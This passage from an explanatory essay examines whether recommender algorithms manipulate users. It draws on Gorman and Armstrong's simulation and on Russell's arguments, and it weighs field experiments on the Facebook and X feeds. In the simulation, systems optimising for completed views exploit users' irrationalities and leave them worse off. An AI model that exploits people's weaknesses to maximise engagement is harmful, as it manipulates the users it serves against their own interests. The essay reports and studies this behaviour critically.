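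Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results for 150 simulated users. A system with accurate information about both their values and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them worse off by about 2.4 units. A system that always picked the video they would most enjoy got them to finish about 46% and left them better off by about 3 units.

Gorman and Armstrong also tested systems that started with partial information about users. A system given only users' values and one given only their irrationalities were equally good at getting people to watch. The one given their values did less harm at first, because it could attract people only by offering something they would enjoy. They conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to have information about people's irrationalities than about their values, and that machines should learn values directly rather than by working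 backwards from a model of human bias.

The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that, in this model, a system's goal matters more than its initial knowledge. The advantage of starting with knowledge of only people's values was temporary, because the system learned their weaknesses from what they watched. In the end, every system that pursued completed views did about as much harm as the one that had known everything from the start.

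The advice is also hard to follow when a machine learns from behaviour. To infer what a procrastinator like Alice wants, the machine must account for the extra weight she gives the present. The same knowledge would help it sell her things she will regret buying.

### Do social media feeds change people?

Russell thinks that social media companies have already built systems like Bob's. In a slide from *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he first describes maximising clicks as "learning what people want", then corrects this to "modifying people to be more predictable". In *Human Compatible*, he adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so an algorithm can get more clicks by making its users more extreme.

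If Russell is right, feeds change people's views, the changes make people more extreme and predictable, and the algorithms cause these changes because predictable people click more. Field experiments have mostly tested the first of these claims.

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta turned off Facebook's algorithm for some users. According to Bocconi University, this had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Taken alone, the result counts against Russell. But as Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out, such experiments could not show whether the algorithm had already influenced people before researchers switched it off.

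In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe a seven-week experiment from 2023. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological feed. Some participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

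People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, according to Particle's *Nature Study Finds X's 'For You' Algorithm Skews Exposure Right*. People who switched the other way barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose accounts kept appearing in their feeds after it was off.

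This makes the Facebook result less reassuring, since years of using an algorithm could have an effect that a few weeks without it wouldn't reverse. But it doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had such an effect, because X and Facebook are different platforms and the experiments took place three years apart. X's algorithm also promoted conservative posts and activists and demoted traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia. Another company's algorithm might favour something else or have no political slant.

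The X experiment gives Russell less support on extremism, because it offers little evidence that the feed made people extreme. The average user moved in one political direction, which is different from the two sides moving further apart. Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable change in which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side, though seven weeks may be too short for such changes.

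It also doesn't show that users became more predictable or that the algorithm got more clicks by changing them. If people click on activists' posts today, an algorithm trained only to get the next click will show them those posts, and any change in their views will be a side effect. Russell's explanation is right only if the algorithm selects posts partly for their later effect on users. Researchers could test this by comparing a feed trained to maximize the next click with one trained to maximize clicks over several months. If the second feed changed people more, and they became easier to predict and clicked more as a result, that would be much stronger evidence for his claim.
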